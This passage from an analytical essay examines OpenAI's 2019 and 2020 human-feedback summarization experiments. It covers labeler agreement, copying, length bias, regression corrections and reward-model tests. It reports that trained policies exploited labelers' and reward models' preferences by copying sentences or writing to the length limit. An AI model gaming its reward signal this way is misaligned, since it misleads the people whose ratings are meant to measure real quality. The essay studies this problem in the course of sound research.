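The evidence for this is weak. Labelers might be careful on easy queries and guess on hard ones, which would raise their agreement above 30 percent. But random mistakes alone should not make labelers agree with each other more often than with an author, so it is safer to compare those two rates, 46 percent and 38 percent. If the ± figures are standard errors, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

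The sample also included only outputs from the starting model, which rarely copied on TL;DR. The table therefore provides little evidence of how labelers compared a copy with a paraphrase, and their shared standard could have been something else, such as a preference for detail. The researchers did not publish a similar check for CNN/DM.

In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues report that *authors* agreed with labelers 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on TL;DR, but the appendix table gives the same figures for agreement *between labelers*. They most likely took the figures from the wrong row when writing the text. If the text is correct, though, the evidence for a shared standard disappears.

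### What the instructions and quality checks missed

The labelers' instructions made copying a safe choice. OpenAI told labelers that a good summary was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own. A summary was bad if it included information that was not in the source or, for CNN/DM, quotations that did not appear word for word in the article. OpenAI did not ask for original wording or mention copying or length in the instructions.

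Copying whole sentences almost guarantees that a summary adds no new information, and it keeps quotations exact. The summary can still leave out important points, but a labeler has to read the source to notice. To guide labelers, the researchers also gave the labeling company, Scale AI, about 100 example comparisons in addition to the written instructions.

Scale checked freelance labelers by mixing benchmark questions into their work and removing freelancers who did badly on them. To make the benchmark, it had a small group of trusted labelers answer many queries and kept the queries on which several of them agreed. This check is a good way to catch people who answer at random, but it is less likely to catch a shortcut that the trusted labelers also use, since their agreement determines which answer counts as correct.

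The benchmark questions came from the starting model's outputs. Freelancers could not tell them from ordinary queries at the beginning of a run, but the two became distinguishable as the policy changed, so a freelancer could in principle have taken more care with the benchmarks. More importantly, a freelancer's good answers about the starting model's summaries did not show how well they were judging a set of copied summaries.

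Online data collection left little time to correct labeling problems. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's answers, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Even the offline experiments used the same fast turnaround, because the team had initially believed that online collection would be essential. The researchers routinely labeled results themselves, but they concluded that they had failed to detect and penalize the labelers' reliance on copying.

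They also blamed the way they had posed the question. A labeler choosing among four flawed summaries has to decide whether a false detail is worse than a missing point. Careful labelers will weigh these differently, which makes careless work hard to spot. The researchers suggested asking labelers to describe what was wrong with a summary or to propose a correction. Two labelers might disagree about the worst problem and still agree that each had found a real one. A labeler who had to describe what was wrong with the television summary, for instance, would have had a reason to look for the missing complaint about the seventh season. In 2020 the team kept the comparisons but worked much more closely with the labelers.

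## How labeling changed in 2020 and what happened to copying

For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through two labeling companies and the freelancing site Upwork, and supervised them directly. The company explained that its 2019 labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. Most of the new procedures made it harder, or less worthwhile, to judge a summary without reading it properly.

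### Removing the reasons to hurry

The 2019 summarization runs needed each label back within about half an hour. The large batches of 2020 gave the researchers time to look for bad labels before training on them. They trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, and the training sets grew from about 10,800 comparisons to 41,900, 47,100 and finally 64,700. The researchers had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

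OpenAI had traced the copying shortcut to the labelers' wish to work as quickly as possible. The new contractors earned an hourly wage, so rushing no longer earned labelers more money. Some pressure to work fast remained, because the team kept only labelers who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

Labelers also completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why, so someone who always picked the copied summary would soon have learned that the researchers disagreed. The company that did the labeling in 2019 had worked from about 100 examples and a few lines of instructions.

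### Reading the summary before the post

A labeler needs the source at hand to spot a copied sentence quickly. In 2020, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, called a "naive interpretation", before they saw the post. The researchers found that this revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

Having labelers write their interpretation of a summary before reading the post could plausibly have caught misleading copies such as the 2019 summary of the television post. A labeler who had read only that summary would have written that the author loved the show, and would then have found the complaint about the seventh season in the post.

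Labelers next compared the two summaries on a 9-point scale that recorded which one they preferred and how confident they were. The reward model's loss used only the preference. For each labeler, the researchers found the confidence level above which they expected the labeler's choices to agree with the researchers' own 80 percent of the time. They then selected reward models by testing them on labels above that level.

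The researchers also monitored labelers after training. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show labelers where they differed. Labelers could discuss hard comparisons in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes talk to a researcher by video. The team dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether standards were drifting, it included comparisons between the supervised baseline and the reference summaries in most batches, and the share of wins for each stayed roughly constant. The team collected the earliest labels under looser procedures, which it tightened as the project went on.

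### What counted as a good summary

The instructions listed six qualities, with the ones nearer the top generally counting for more:

1. **Essence:** whether the summary represents the post well.
2. **Clarity:** whether it is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly.
3. **Accuracy:** whether it contains "the same information as the longer post".
4. **Purpose:** whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
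5. **Concise:** whether it is "short and to-the-point".
6. **Style:** whether it sounds like the post.

The researchers told labelers that there were no fixed rules for trading these off and that they would learn through practice and feedback.

Copying is not on the list, but the ranking discourages it. Essence comes first, and an arbitrary handful of copied sentences tends to fail on essence. Copied sentences would do very well on style, but style comes last. The ranking is less helpful against length. "Concise" is fifth of six, and the wording under "Accuracy" covers completeness as much as truth, so a labeler following the list had good reason to accept a longer summary if it held more of the post.

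One comparison the researchers picked out as difficult shows the trade-offs. A woman planning her wedding is having trouble with her bridal party and is anxious about shopping for a dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she might cry in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned both the dresses and the bridal party but claimed that she had doubts about trying dresses on, which she never quite says. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

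### Agreement after correcting for chance

By 2020 labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent on TL;DR in 2019. Those percentages exaggerate the improvement, because two people guessing at random agree half the time when they choose between two summaries and only a quarter of the time when they choose among four. A standard correction measures how far the agreement gets from chance towards perfection:

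$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Random choices score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The 2020 figures in the table come from comparisons between summaries written by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, the type of comparison the researchers had labeled most often themselves.

| Who was compared | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
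|---|---|---|---|---|
| two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| a researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 68.6% | 0.37 |

Researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, while agreement between researchers and labelers roughly tripled. In 2019 labelers had agreed with each other more than with the researchers, a weak sign that they shared a standard of their own. In 2020 they agreed more with the researchers. (They even agreed with researchers slightly more than researchers agreed with each other, but that difference is smaller than its standard error.)

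The two tasks are only roughly comparable, because correcting for chance removes lucky guesses but does not make picking the best of four summaries as easy as picking the better of two. A simple model can estimate the effect of this difference. It assumes that people's impressions of a summary's quality follow a normal distribution and that the correlation between impressions is the same for any two people. Under this model, 38 percent agreement on the best of four implies a correlation of about 0.33. That correlation would produce about 61 percent agreement on pairs, or 0.22 after correction, so the change in format explains only a little of the rise.

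Other differences also favour 2020. The researchers left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, whereas the 2019 figures came from forced choices. In 2019 people were also judging summaries from a model that had never learned to summarize and often made things up. Agreement depends heavily on the material, and in 2020 it ranged from about 65 percent, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent, for the most proficient on the easiest. For the whole set of training comparisons, the researchers estimated that labelers agreed with them 73 percent of the time, or 0.46 after correcting for chance. That figure better represents the labels that trained the reward model, and it is still far above the 0.17 from 2019.

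### How much the 2020 models copied

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* measures copying using bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words. The researchers took the longest series of bigrams that appears in the same order in both the source and the summary, allowing gaps, and divided its length by the number of bigrams in the summary. A summary made of whole sentences copied in order would score close to 100 percent.

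| Model | TL;DR, 1.3B | TL;DR, 6.7B | CNN/DM, 1.3B | CNN/DM, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained only | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| supervised baseline | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| trained on human feedback | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

None of these models had trained on CNN/DM summaries. On both datasets, human feedback made the smaller model copy somewhat more than its supervised baseline and the larger model somewhat less. The larger model may have been better at paraphrasing without introducing mistakes, and so had less to gain from copying. But there was only one final policy of each size, so the difference could also come from variation between training runs. The smaller policy had also drifted further from its baseline, by 18 nats compared with 14.

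These percentages are not directly comparable to the 71 percent of sentences that the 2019 policy copied whole on TL;DR, because bigram overlap also counts short borrowed phrases. But they do rule out a return to wholesale copying, because if 71 percent of a summary's text were whole sentences copied in their original order, the overlap would be at least about 71 percent.

A sample from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model illustrates this kind of overlap. In the post, a woman with two jobs had forgotten to tell one boss about her schedule at the other. The summary ends "I royally screwed up. What can I do to redeem myself?" Both phrases come from one longer sentence in the post. The model joined them to a reworded account of the mix-up, whereas the 2019 policy would typically have copied complete sentences.

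### Better labels or a better starting point

The new labeling process may not have been necessary to stop the copying. The 2020 policy started from the supervised baseline, which already wrote summaries in its own words, and the KL penalty kept the policy close to that baseline. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same starting point in 2019 with the old labelers, and that policy copied only 6 percent of its sentences on TL;DR. That policy paraphrased badly, but the 2020 models were larger and had more pretraining, so they could probably paraphrase with fewer mistakes.

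The mix of comparisons also changed. During training in 2019, labelers had chosen only among summaries written by models. In 2020, about 44 percent of the comparisons included a human-written reference summary, so the reward model was trained on many good paraphrases that labelers could reward. Less than a quarter of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so any habit such a policy developed was less likely to dominate the data.

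Labelers' judgments of simple copying baselines, which involve no trained policy, are better evidence that the labelers themselves had changed. In 2019 they preferred lead-3 to the TL;DR references 97 percent of the time, but in 2020 they rated copying baselines poorly. The researchers published ratings for three randomly chosen posts, on a scale from 1 to 7. Copies of the first two sentences received 7 for accuracy every time, but 3, 1 and 2 overall. One copy conveyed only that the writer had been happily dating her boyfriend for a year, although the post was about his video game habit. The references received 6, 6 and 7 overall, even though one got 4 for accuracy.

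Neither model size nor the choice of starting point can explain that reversal. Differences in the summaries being compared may explain some of it, since the 2020 baseline copied two sentences rather than three and the researchers had filtered out many poor references. Still, labelers who picked summaries mainly because they were copied seem unlikely to have rated these copies so low.

On news articles, though, labelers still preferred lead-3 to the references, which was the main reason the team had not trained on news. T5, a summarization model from Google, also beat the references there while copying extensively. To check whether the labelers were making a mistake, the researchers looked at 143 articles and found 20 where labelers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 13 of those, the reference left out a key point, often because the news site had written its highlights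 for people who had already read the headline. In 10, the reference included information that was not in the article. The labelers' written explanations made sense to the researchers, who concluded that the judgments were reasonable.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper asked whether the researchers had tested their claim that offline feedback, by which they meant feedback collected in batches, was better than online feedback. They had not run that comparison. The 2019 project had compared online collection with labels gathered only from the starting model, and online collection had done better on summarization. Ziegler and colleagues cited a 2016 dialogue study in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation. That is a reason to think batches did no harm, but the main argument for them is that they gave the researchers time to check labels.

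Another reviewer of OpenAI's paper wanted the 2019 system included as a baseline and said that close contact with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". The request for a baseline was sensible, because without one nobody can tell how the 2020 labelers would have judged the old system's copied summaries. This reviewer later raised the score from 2 to 6, conceding that the first review had completely underestimated the work. A third reviewer asked for more analysis of how the quality and diversity of the comparisons affect the reward model. The meta-reviewer found little technical novelty but praised the strong results and the usefulness of the dataset.

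The researchers tested whether removing doubtful labels would help. Dropping low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and excluding labelers who agreed less with the researchers brought no improvement. If the change in labeling reduced the copying, giving people a different standard probably mattered more than making them more consistent.

That standard came from the researchers, who explained their choices during training and kept the labelers who agreed with them. High agreement shows that they passed the standard on, but not whether it was sound. Researchers who had discussed comparisons agreed about 95 percent of the time, but discussion can produce shared mistakes as well as correct them. If the researchers overrated longer summaries, a labeler who did the same would have counted as a good one.

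## Longer summaries in 2020 and how the researchers controlled for length

The 2020 labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that its models had "converged to the longest allowable length" as a result. When labelers chose one of these summaries over a shorter human one, they might have preferred it for its quality or only for its length. The researchers tried to separate the two by restricting the range of lengths in advance and later estimating how labelers would have voted if both summaries had been equally long.

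### Narrowing the range of lengths

The restriction was the one described earlier: reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and fewer than 48 tokens for the policy. Together with some lighter filters, such as one for profanity, it cut the number of posts from 287,790 to 123,169. It also raised the standard that the policy had to meet. The researchers found that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and their reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average, which lowers the odds of a labeler preferring one by a factor of about 1.6. (The reward model itself favoured longer summaries, so length may account for some of that difference.)

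The filter applied only to the reference summaries. Reinforcement learning needs no references, so the researchers went back to the larger set of posts for that stage. The comparisons that trained the reward model also covered a wider range of lengths. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), in which Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the TL;DR pipeline with open models and code, reports summaries of up to 169 tokens in those comparisons. The median length was 32 tokens for the summaries labelers chose and 30 for the ones they rejected.

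A penalty probably kept the policy under 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues observed that the model OpenAI released always finishes its summaries within the limit. They suspect a rule like the one from 2019, in which the policy writes 48 tokens, the software discards everything after the policy's end marker, and a summary without an end marker gets a fixed score of −1. Such a rule would penalize summaries that run over the limit, but it would not penalize a 47-token summary any more than a 30-token one.

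Filtering the references helped most with the later statistical analysis. The researchers explained that their policies wrote summaries near the upper length limit, so they needed references of similar length for comparison.

### Why the policies wrote up to the limit

A longer summary can cover more of the post. To see where their policies had improved, the researchers asked labelers to rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Coverage measured how much of the post's important information the summary contained. A summary missing at least one important piece of information scored 4, and a summary could score 7 only if it was missing none.

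*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the models trained on human feedback beat the supervised baselines on all four ratings, with the largest improvement in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for its supervised baseline and 23 percent for the reference summaries. Models that scored higher on coverage also scored higher overall.

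None of the three specific ratings measured brevity. Labelers could give a wordy summary a lower overall score, but the rubric didn't instruct them to. The instructions for comparisons did list concision, fifth of six qualities.

One example from the paper shows what the extra words added. A young man nervous about a first date at the beach asks for tips. The reference summary has 21 words, the supervised baseline's has 25 and the feedback model's has 28. The feedback model's summary mentions that this is his first date ever, that it is tomorrow and that the couple will cycle to the beach. It also includes his mix of nerves and excitement and his request for advice, and it ends with "Thanks!"

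Neither of the other summaries includes the day or the cycling, and the supervised baseline also doesn't mention that he is nervous. Including these details improves coverage, though not all of them matter much to someone giving advice, and "Thanks!" adds no information.

Labelers had a fairly weak preference for longer summaries when both came from the same model. The researchers measured how often labelers chose the longer summary, comparing only summaries from the same model so that differences in skill between models would not affect the result. Labelers chose the longer one 54 percent of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline and 57 percent for the larger baseline, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

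Training can greatly amplify a preference of that size. If two summaries start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponential formula described earlier turns a 57 to 43 preference for the longer one into odds of about 280 to 1 in its favor, though real training stops well short of that.

The KL penalty limits this growth. In a test on TL;DR with a different model, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that removing the penalty increased output length from 51 to 220. Judged by GPT-4, the shorter summaries had a win rate of 58 percent and the longer ones 42 percent. OpenAI's policies also had the 48-token limit, so their summaries could not have grown that long.

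### Estimating the preference at equal length

The second control was a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. The researchers fitted it to their human comparisons using two features: which policy wrote each summary, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. In symbols, the model is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(a_A - a_B + g \log\frac{\text{len}_A}{\text{len}_B}\right),$$

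where $\sigma$ is the same function that turned score differences into probabilities in the reward model's loss. Each policy has one number, $a$, for how much labelers like its summaries apart from their length. The slope $g$ measures how much a length advantage helps. After fitting the model, the researchers set the log ratio to zero, as if both summaries were equally long. This leaves $\sigma(a_A - a_B)$, the length-controlled preference.

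A length advantage multiplies policy A's odds of winning by $(\text{len}_A/\text{len}_B)^g$, so the correction divides the odds by the same factor. Suppose $g = 1$, every summary from policy A is 25 percent longer than the summary it is compared with, and A wins 70 percent of the time. Its odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Dividing by 1.25 gives 1.87, or a win rate of about 65 percent.

OpenAI did not publish the fitted value of $g$, but 1 is a plausible guess. On news articles, the lengths of the larger supervised baseline's summaries had a standard deviation of about a quarter of their mean. If its Reddit summaries varied as much, $g = 1$ would make the longer of two summaries win about 57 percent of the time, the rate the researchers found. This is only a rough check, because the variation in length comes from a different dataset.

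The regression can estimate $g$ only if each policy's summaries vary in length. If one policy always wrote 45 tokens and another always wrote 30, a preference for the first could reflect length or skill, and the researchers could not separate the two. When lengths vary and overlap, they can check whether a policy wins more often on the posts where its summary is relatively long. The range from 24 to 48 tokens mattered because it left many references about as long as the policies' summaries.

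The method still depends on several assumptions. It uses one value of $g$ for every policy, so it assumes a 25 percent length advantage helps a good summarizer as much as a poor one. It also assumes this advantage helps equally at any length, so going from 24 to 30 tokens helps as much as going from 36 to 45. The formula has no point at which a summary becomes too long. Finally, a policy probably writes more about complicated posts. If it also does better than its opponent on those posts for other reasons, the regression will count that advantage as an effect of length.

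### What remained after the correction

Controlling for length reduced the feedback models' win rate against the references by about 5 points, from 70 to 65 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Measured in log odds, this removed about a quarter of that model's advantage over the references. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also estimates that length explains about a third of the gap between this model and its supervised baseline.

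The researchers also plotted quality against summary length, and the larger feedback model beat both its supervised baseline and the reference summaries across the whole range. This comparison depends less on the exact form of the regression, because it doesn't assume that length has the same effect on quality everywhere in the range. Length alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

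Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) later applied a similar correction for length on the same task and found a larger effect. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they trained summarizers from the language model PaLM 2 on OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons. They also trained a version on preferences from a language model instead of people, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Human raters then ranked the summaries.

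| Comparison | Raw win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| human feedback vs. supervised baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI feedback vs. supervised baseline | 71% | 59% |
| AI feedback vs. human feedback | 50% | 47% |

Summaries averaged 161 characters from the model trained with human feedback, 164 from the one trained with AI feedback and 132 from the supervised baseline. The human-feedback model exceeded an even split by 23 points, and length accounted for 12 of them, or about half. OpenAI estimated that length accounted for a third of the corresponding gap.

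The studies differ in ways that could produce this. Lee and colleagues compared the feedback model directly with its baseline, whereas OpenAI compared both with the references. Lee and colleagues also fitted a separate regression for each pair of policies and used the ratio of lengths instead of its logarithm. Putting their averages into OpenAI's formula anyway, a fall from 73 to 61 percent with summaries 22 percent longer implies a slope of about 2.8. This slope is a steep reward for length, though some of it may come from other qualities that longer summaries tend to have.

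After correcting for length, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement over the baseline on another dataset, of preferences among Reddit comments. They also called their length correction imperfect, because it assumes that the regression has correctly learned how length affects preference. They thought it would be sounder to add a term to the training loss that makes all policies write summaries of similar length. *TokenRatio* (2026) still applies a version of the regression to TL;DR summaries.

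### The 2024 replication

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in their replication. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries nearly 80 percent of the time.

The trained policies generally wrote longer summaries than their supervised baselines. When Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by length relative to the reference, the policies still beat the baselines in every group, but they won more often as their summaries got longer. The researchers suggested that GPT-3.5, the judge, may prefer longer summaries, or that longer summaries may really be closer to what people want. The judge's prompt doesn't settle which explanation is right, because its criteria included both coverage and avoiding unimportant details.

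One of their experiments gives more direct evidence. PPO has an optional step, called reward whitening, that rescales the rewards within each batch of training examples. Policies trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won less often. When the replicators compared summaries of similar length, the policies with and without whitening performed about equally well. Whitening had apparently changed the length of the summaries but not their quality, although the raw win rate alone would have suggested that it harmed quality.

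The replicators also identified a cause of long outputs unrelated to preferences. Many training programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill the unused space after it. If the software ignores that token during supervised training, the model never learns to stop and often carries on writing. The replicators used separate tokens, so this mistake does not explain their result, but it could inflate lengths in other projects.

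Two of the replication's 1-billion-parameter runs failed, drifting very far from their starting models and producing strings of words without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their outputs to the references less than 20 percent of the time. The clearest length comparison in the paper, for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, shows results from a single seed. Because the judge was a language model, the replication is stronger evidence about how the training behaves than about what human labelers want.

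### Testing the method on news articles

The news results test the length correction more severely because the summaries differ much more in length. The feedback models had learned to write short summaries of Reddit posts, and their CNN/DM summaries were also short, with about half as many tokens as those from models trained on news. Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7, so the researchers used linear regression to estimate how much the score rose with each additional 100 characters. The last column converts this estimate into the score gain from making an average summary 10 percent longer.

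| Summaries | Average length in characters (standard deviation) | Average score | Gain per 100 characters | Gain from 10% more length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised on TL;DR, 6.7B | 127 (31) | 4.41 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| human feedback, 1.3B | 166 (30) | 4.86 | 1.28 | 0.21 |
| human feedback, 6.7B | 175 (30) | 5.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| supervised on CNN/DM, 6.7B | 300 (103) | 5.40 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| references | 314 (119) | 5.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
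| T5 | 316 (95) | 5.92 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| lead-3 | 475 (114) | 6.23 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Each longer set of summaries in the table also scored higher, which is reason enough to want a correction for length. Adding three weaker models, whose summaries ran to about 140 characters, would break the pattern slightly. But the slopes vary so much that it is hard to know which correction to make. Even with length measured by percentage, as in the Reddit regression, the same increase went with a gain in score about five times as large for the smaller feedback model as for the references. Some of this variation may be noise, and the researchers published no margins of error for the slopes. If Reddit summaries varied as much, the single $g$ in the TL;DR regression would be an average of very different effects.

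Consider lead-3, which scored 0.69 points higher than the references but was also about 50 percent longer. The researchers estimated its score at the references' average length by moving it along its own slope:

$$6.23 - 0.34 \times \frac{475 - 314}{100} \approx 5.68.$$

That is still slightly above the references' 5.54. The researchers were troubled that copying three sentences could match a perfect imitation of the references, because it made them question whether this dataset needed sophisticated summarizers.

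One could equally well use the references' slope of 0.14, which lowers lead-3 only to about 6.0. Length then explains one third of the gap instead of four fifths. Neither slope is obviously right. Lead-3's slope comes from comparing articles with longer and shorter opening sentences, which is different from cutting a given lead-3 summary to 314 characters. The references' slope describes how editors' highlights improve with length, and copied sentences may improve at a different rate.

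At least 314 characters lies within about one and a half standard deviations of lead-3's average. The larger feedback model averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, so moving it to 314 takes it more than four and a half standard deviations beyond its average:

$$5.25 + 0.87 \times \frac{314 - 175}{100} \approx 6.5.$$

On this estimate, the larger model would easily beat the references and T5, and even lead-3 at its full length. But the same calculation gives the smaller feedback model about 6.75, higher than the larger one. At lead-3's 475 characters, the larger model would score almost 7.9, although the scale ends at 7. The model wrote almost no summaries of these lengths, so we can't tell from the data where the improvement would level off.

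OpenAI wrote in its post that, controlling for length, labelers rate the larger feedback model's news summaries above the human references, but it gave no calculation there. Adjusting the references to a shorter length avoids the long extrapolation, since their lengths vary much more. At 175 characters, the references would score about 5.35 using their own slope, slightly above the model's 5.25, and about 5.1 using T5's slope, slightly below it. These numbers therefore do not establish OpenAI's claim, though it may be true.

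*Learning to summarize from human feedback* warns that the two groups of summaries are hard to compare directly because their lengths barely overlap. It reports that the feedback model nearly matches T5 at similar lengths, and suggests that the model would do better if it wrote longer summaries.

### When the references were the problem

Flaws in the references may also help explain lead-3's success. In the 143 labeler judgments the researchers examined, lead-3 beat the reference by 3 points or more 20 times, while the reference won by a similar margin only 7 times. Of the 20 losing references, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information that was not in the article.

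Without those 20 cases, the references' score relative to lead-3 would rise by about 0.5 points, most of the 0.69-point gap. This somewhat overstates the effect, because it removes lead-3's biggest wins but not its 7 biggest losses. If those losses were about as large on average as the 20 wins, removing them too would leave a gap of about 0.4.

The correction for length also removed about 0.5 points when the researchers used lead-3's slope. Length and missing content cannot each separately explain that much of the gap, since together they would explain more than all of it. The two explanations probably overlap. Omitting a key point often makes a reference shorter, so some of what the researchers attributed to missing content when they read the same summaries shows up in the regression as an effect of length.

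The effects of length and content can be hard to separate, as the summaries of one article show. A Dutch technology company had hired a pair of pole-dancing robots to attract visitors to its event in London. The 25-word reference summary described how an artist had built the robots but never mentioned the company or the event, and labelers gave it 3 overall. The larger feedback model's summary was only 16 words long but scored 5 because it stated the main fact.

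Lead-3's 54-word summary of the same article scored 7. Half of it described the promotional models at other technology shows, background that many readers would cut. Its other two sentences added little to what was in the 16-word summary. The 2-point difference is hard to explain by important information alone, although the labeler may have thought the contrast with other shows was the point of the story.

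### Length as a route to quality

Controlling for length would remove only bias if labelers preferred longer summaries just because they looked more thorough. But a longer summary is often better because it includes something the shorter one left out. Length is then what statisticians call a mediator, one of the steps by which a better policy produces a better summary, and controlling for it removes part of the real improvement along with any bias.

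The regression does not separate a preference for the additional facts in longer summaries from a preference for length itself. Suppose one group of labelers reads every summary carefully and values the additional facts, while another barely reads them and picks the longer one. If both groups choose the longer summary equally often, the regression will estimate the same $g$ and subtract the same amount. The drop from 70 to 65 percent therefore measures how much of the preference was associated with length, but not whether labelers were right to prefer the longer summaries.

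The coverage ratings suggest that the longer summaries included more of each post's important information, which would justify some of the preference for them. However, labelers from the same pool gave those ratings, and a long summary may look more complete than it is. A stronger test would be to list the important points of each post before seeing any summaries, then count how many of those points each summary includes and how many of its words cover them.

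The researchers considered the target length an implicit part of the task. They described the choice between brevity and coverage within the 24-to-48-token range as arbitrary, and did not treat the length-corrected 65 percent as the true figure. A reader who is happy to read a 48-token summary could reasonably use the uncorrected 70 percent. The 65 percent is a better measure of how well the policy uses a given amount of space.

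## What the reward models learned about length and other surface cues

During reinforcement learning, each 2020 policy wrote about a million summaries, and only a reward model judged them, so the policies learned the labelers' preferences only as well as the reward model had captured them. The regression on length describes the labelers' votes, so it cannot show whether the reward model matched their preference for longer summaries or exaggerated it. To find out what the reward models had learned, the researchers tested them on edited summaries, pairs of summaries from a single policy, and deliberately bad summaries. In these tests, a reward model "prefers" whichever summary it scores higher.

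### Edits that improved a summary

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers tried to improve existing summaries with minimal edits. The originals were either reference summaries or outputs of the supervised baselines. A different labeler then compared the two versions without knowing which was the edit. The paper's table shows how often each judge preferred the edited version.

| Edits that made the summary | Labelers | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
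|---|---|---|---|
| shorter | 76.2% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| longer | 88.6% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| all edits | 85.6% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

The last row implies that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary. Labelers free to improve a summary however they liked usually made it longer, so length was a reasonable cue to quality for a reward model to learn.

The larger model did as well as the labelers on edits that added words but fell 10 points behind them on edits that removed words. A model that was simply less accurate should have fallen behind on both. Labelers also liked the shortening edits less than the lengthening ones, perhaps because the shortening edits were smaller improvements, but the difference was 12 points for the labelers and 23 for the model.

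The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shortening edits, 62.6 percent for the larger model and 76.4 percent for humans, without explaining the discrepancy. By these figures, the model trails humans by 14 points instead of 10. The researchers published no margins of error for this test and described the set of edits as small.

The larger model also seems to have accepted longer edits rather indiscriminately. It agreed with the labeler on 80.2 percent of them, while two judges who independently approved 89.2 and 88.6 percent of the edits would agree 80.3 percent of the time. When a labeler rejected a longer version, the model was apparently no more likely than usual to reject it too. On shortening edits, agreement was 65.5 percent, compared with about 58 percent for independent judges. These comparisons are rough because labelers rejected few lengthening edits and the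 agreement figures exclude cases where the labeler was uncertain.

Changing a single word could still change the reward a lot. The researchers printed seven small edits, chosen at random from those that changed the reward by more than 0.5. Six raised it. One of these changed a summary from saying that its writer didn't like a girl to saying that he "still" did. This added 0.64 to the reward, which nearly doubles the odds of a labeler choosing the summary. The edit that lowered the reward was to a summary of a story about a friend who smashed the writer's phone on seeing a picture of a tarantula. The editor corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone", and the reward fell by 0.64.

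### Pairs from a single policy

The researchers compared only summaries that the same policy had written with the same sampling settings, so that differences in skill between policies would not affect the result. The table shows how often the longer summary won and how often the one that copied more from the source won. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Longer wins: labelers | Longer wins: 6.7B reward model | More copying wins: labelers | More copying wins: 6.7B reward model |
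|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised, 1.3B, TL;DR | 54.4 ± 1.3% | 54.3 ± 2.3% | 58.0 ± 1.2% | 55.5 ± 2.2% |
| supervised, 6.7B, TL;DR | 56.9 ± 0.6% | 60.3 ± 1.1% | 56.4 ± 0.6% | 58.0 ± 1.2% |
| human feedback, 6.7B, TL;DR | 55.8 ± 2.2% | 59.8 ± 2.2% | 52.7 ± 2.1% | 53.4 ± 2.2% |
| supervised, 6.7B, CNN/DM | 62.4 ± 1.4% | 64.7 ± 1.4% | 49.6 ± 1.4% | 51.7 ± 1.4% |

In three of the four sets, the reward model picked the longer summary more often than labelers did. Only the 3.4-point difference for the larger supervised baseline on TL;DR clearly exceeds its standard error. The average of all four differences, with more weight on the more precise ones, is about 3 points with a standard error of about 1, if we treat the figures as independent.

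A reward model could favour longer summaries more often than individual labelers do without exaggerating their shared preference. Labelers make random slips, which dilute any preference they share, and a reward model trained on thousands of votes can average those slips away. Suppose every pair has a shared verdict, and each labeler gives it except for slips unrelated to length. Two labelers agreed on 70.8 percent of the larger baseline's TL;DR pairs, so each would give the shared verdict about 82 percent of the time. Labelers chose the longer summary 56.9 percent of the time, so the shared verdict would favour it about 61 percent of the time, close to the reward model's 60.3 percent.

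The same calculation gives 57, 63 and 71 percent for the other three sets, all above the reward model's figures. The researchers also pooled the votes of three or more labelers, which removes mistakes more directly. The majority picked the longer summary between 55 and 80 percent of the time, depending on the set, but with standard errors of 4 to 9 points, these figures are too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

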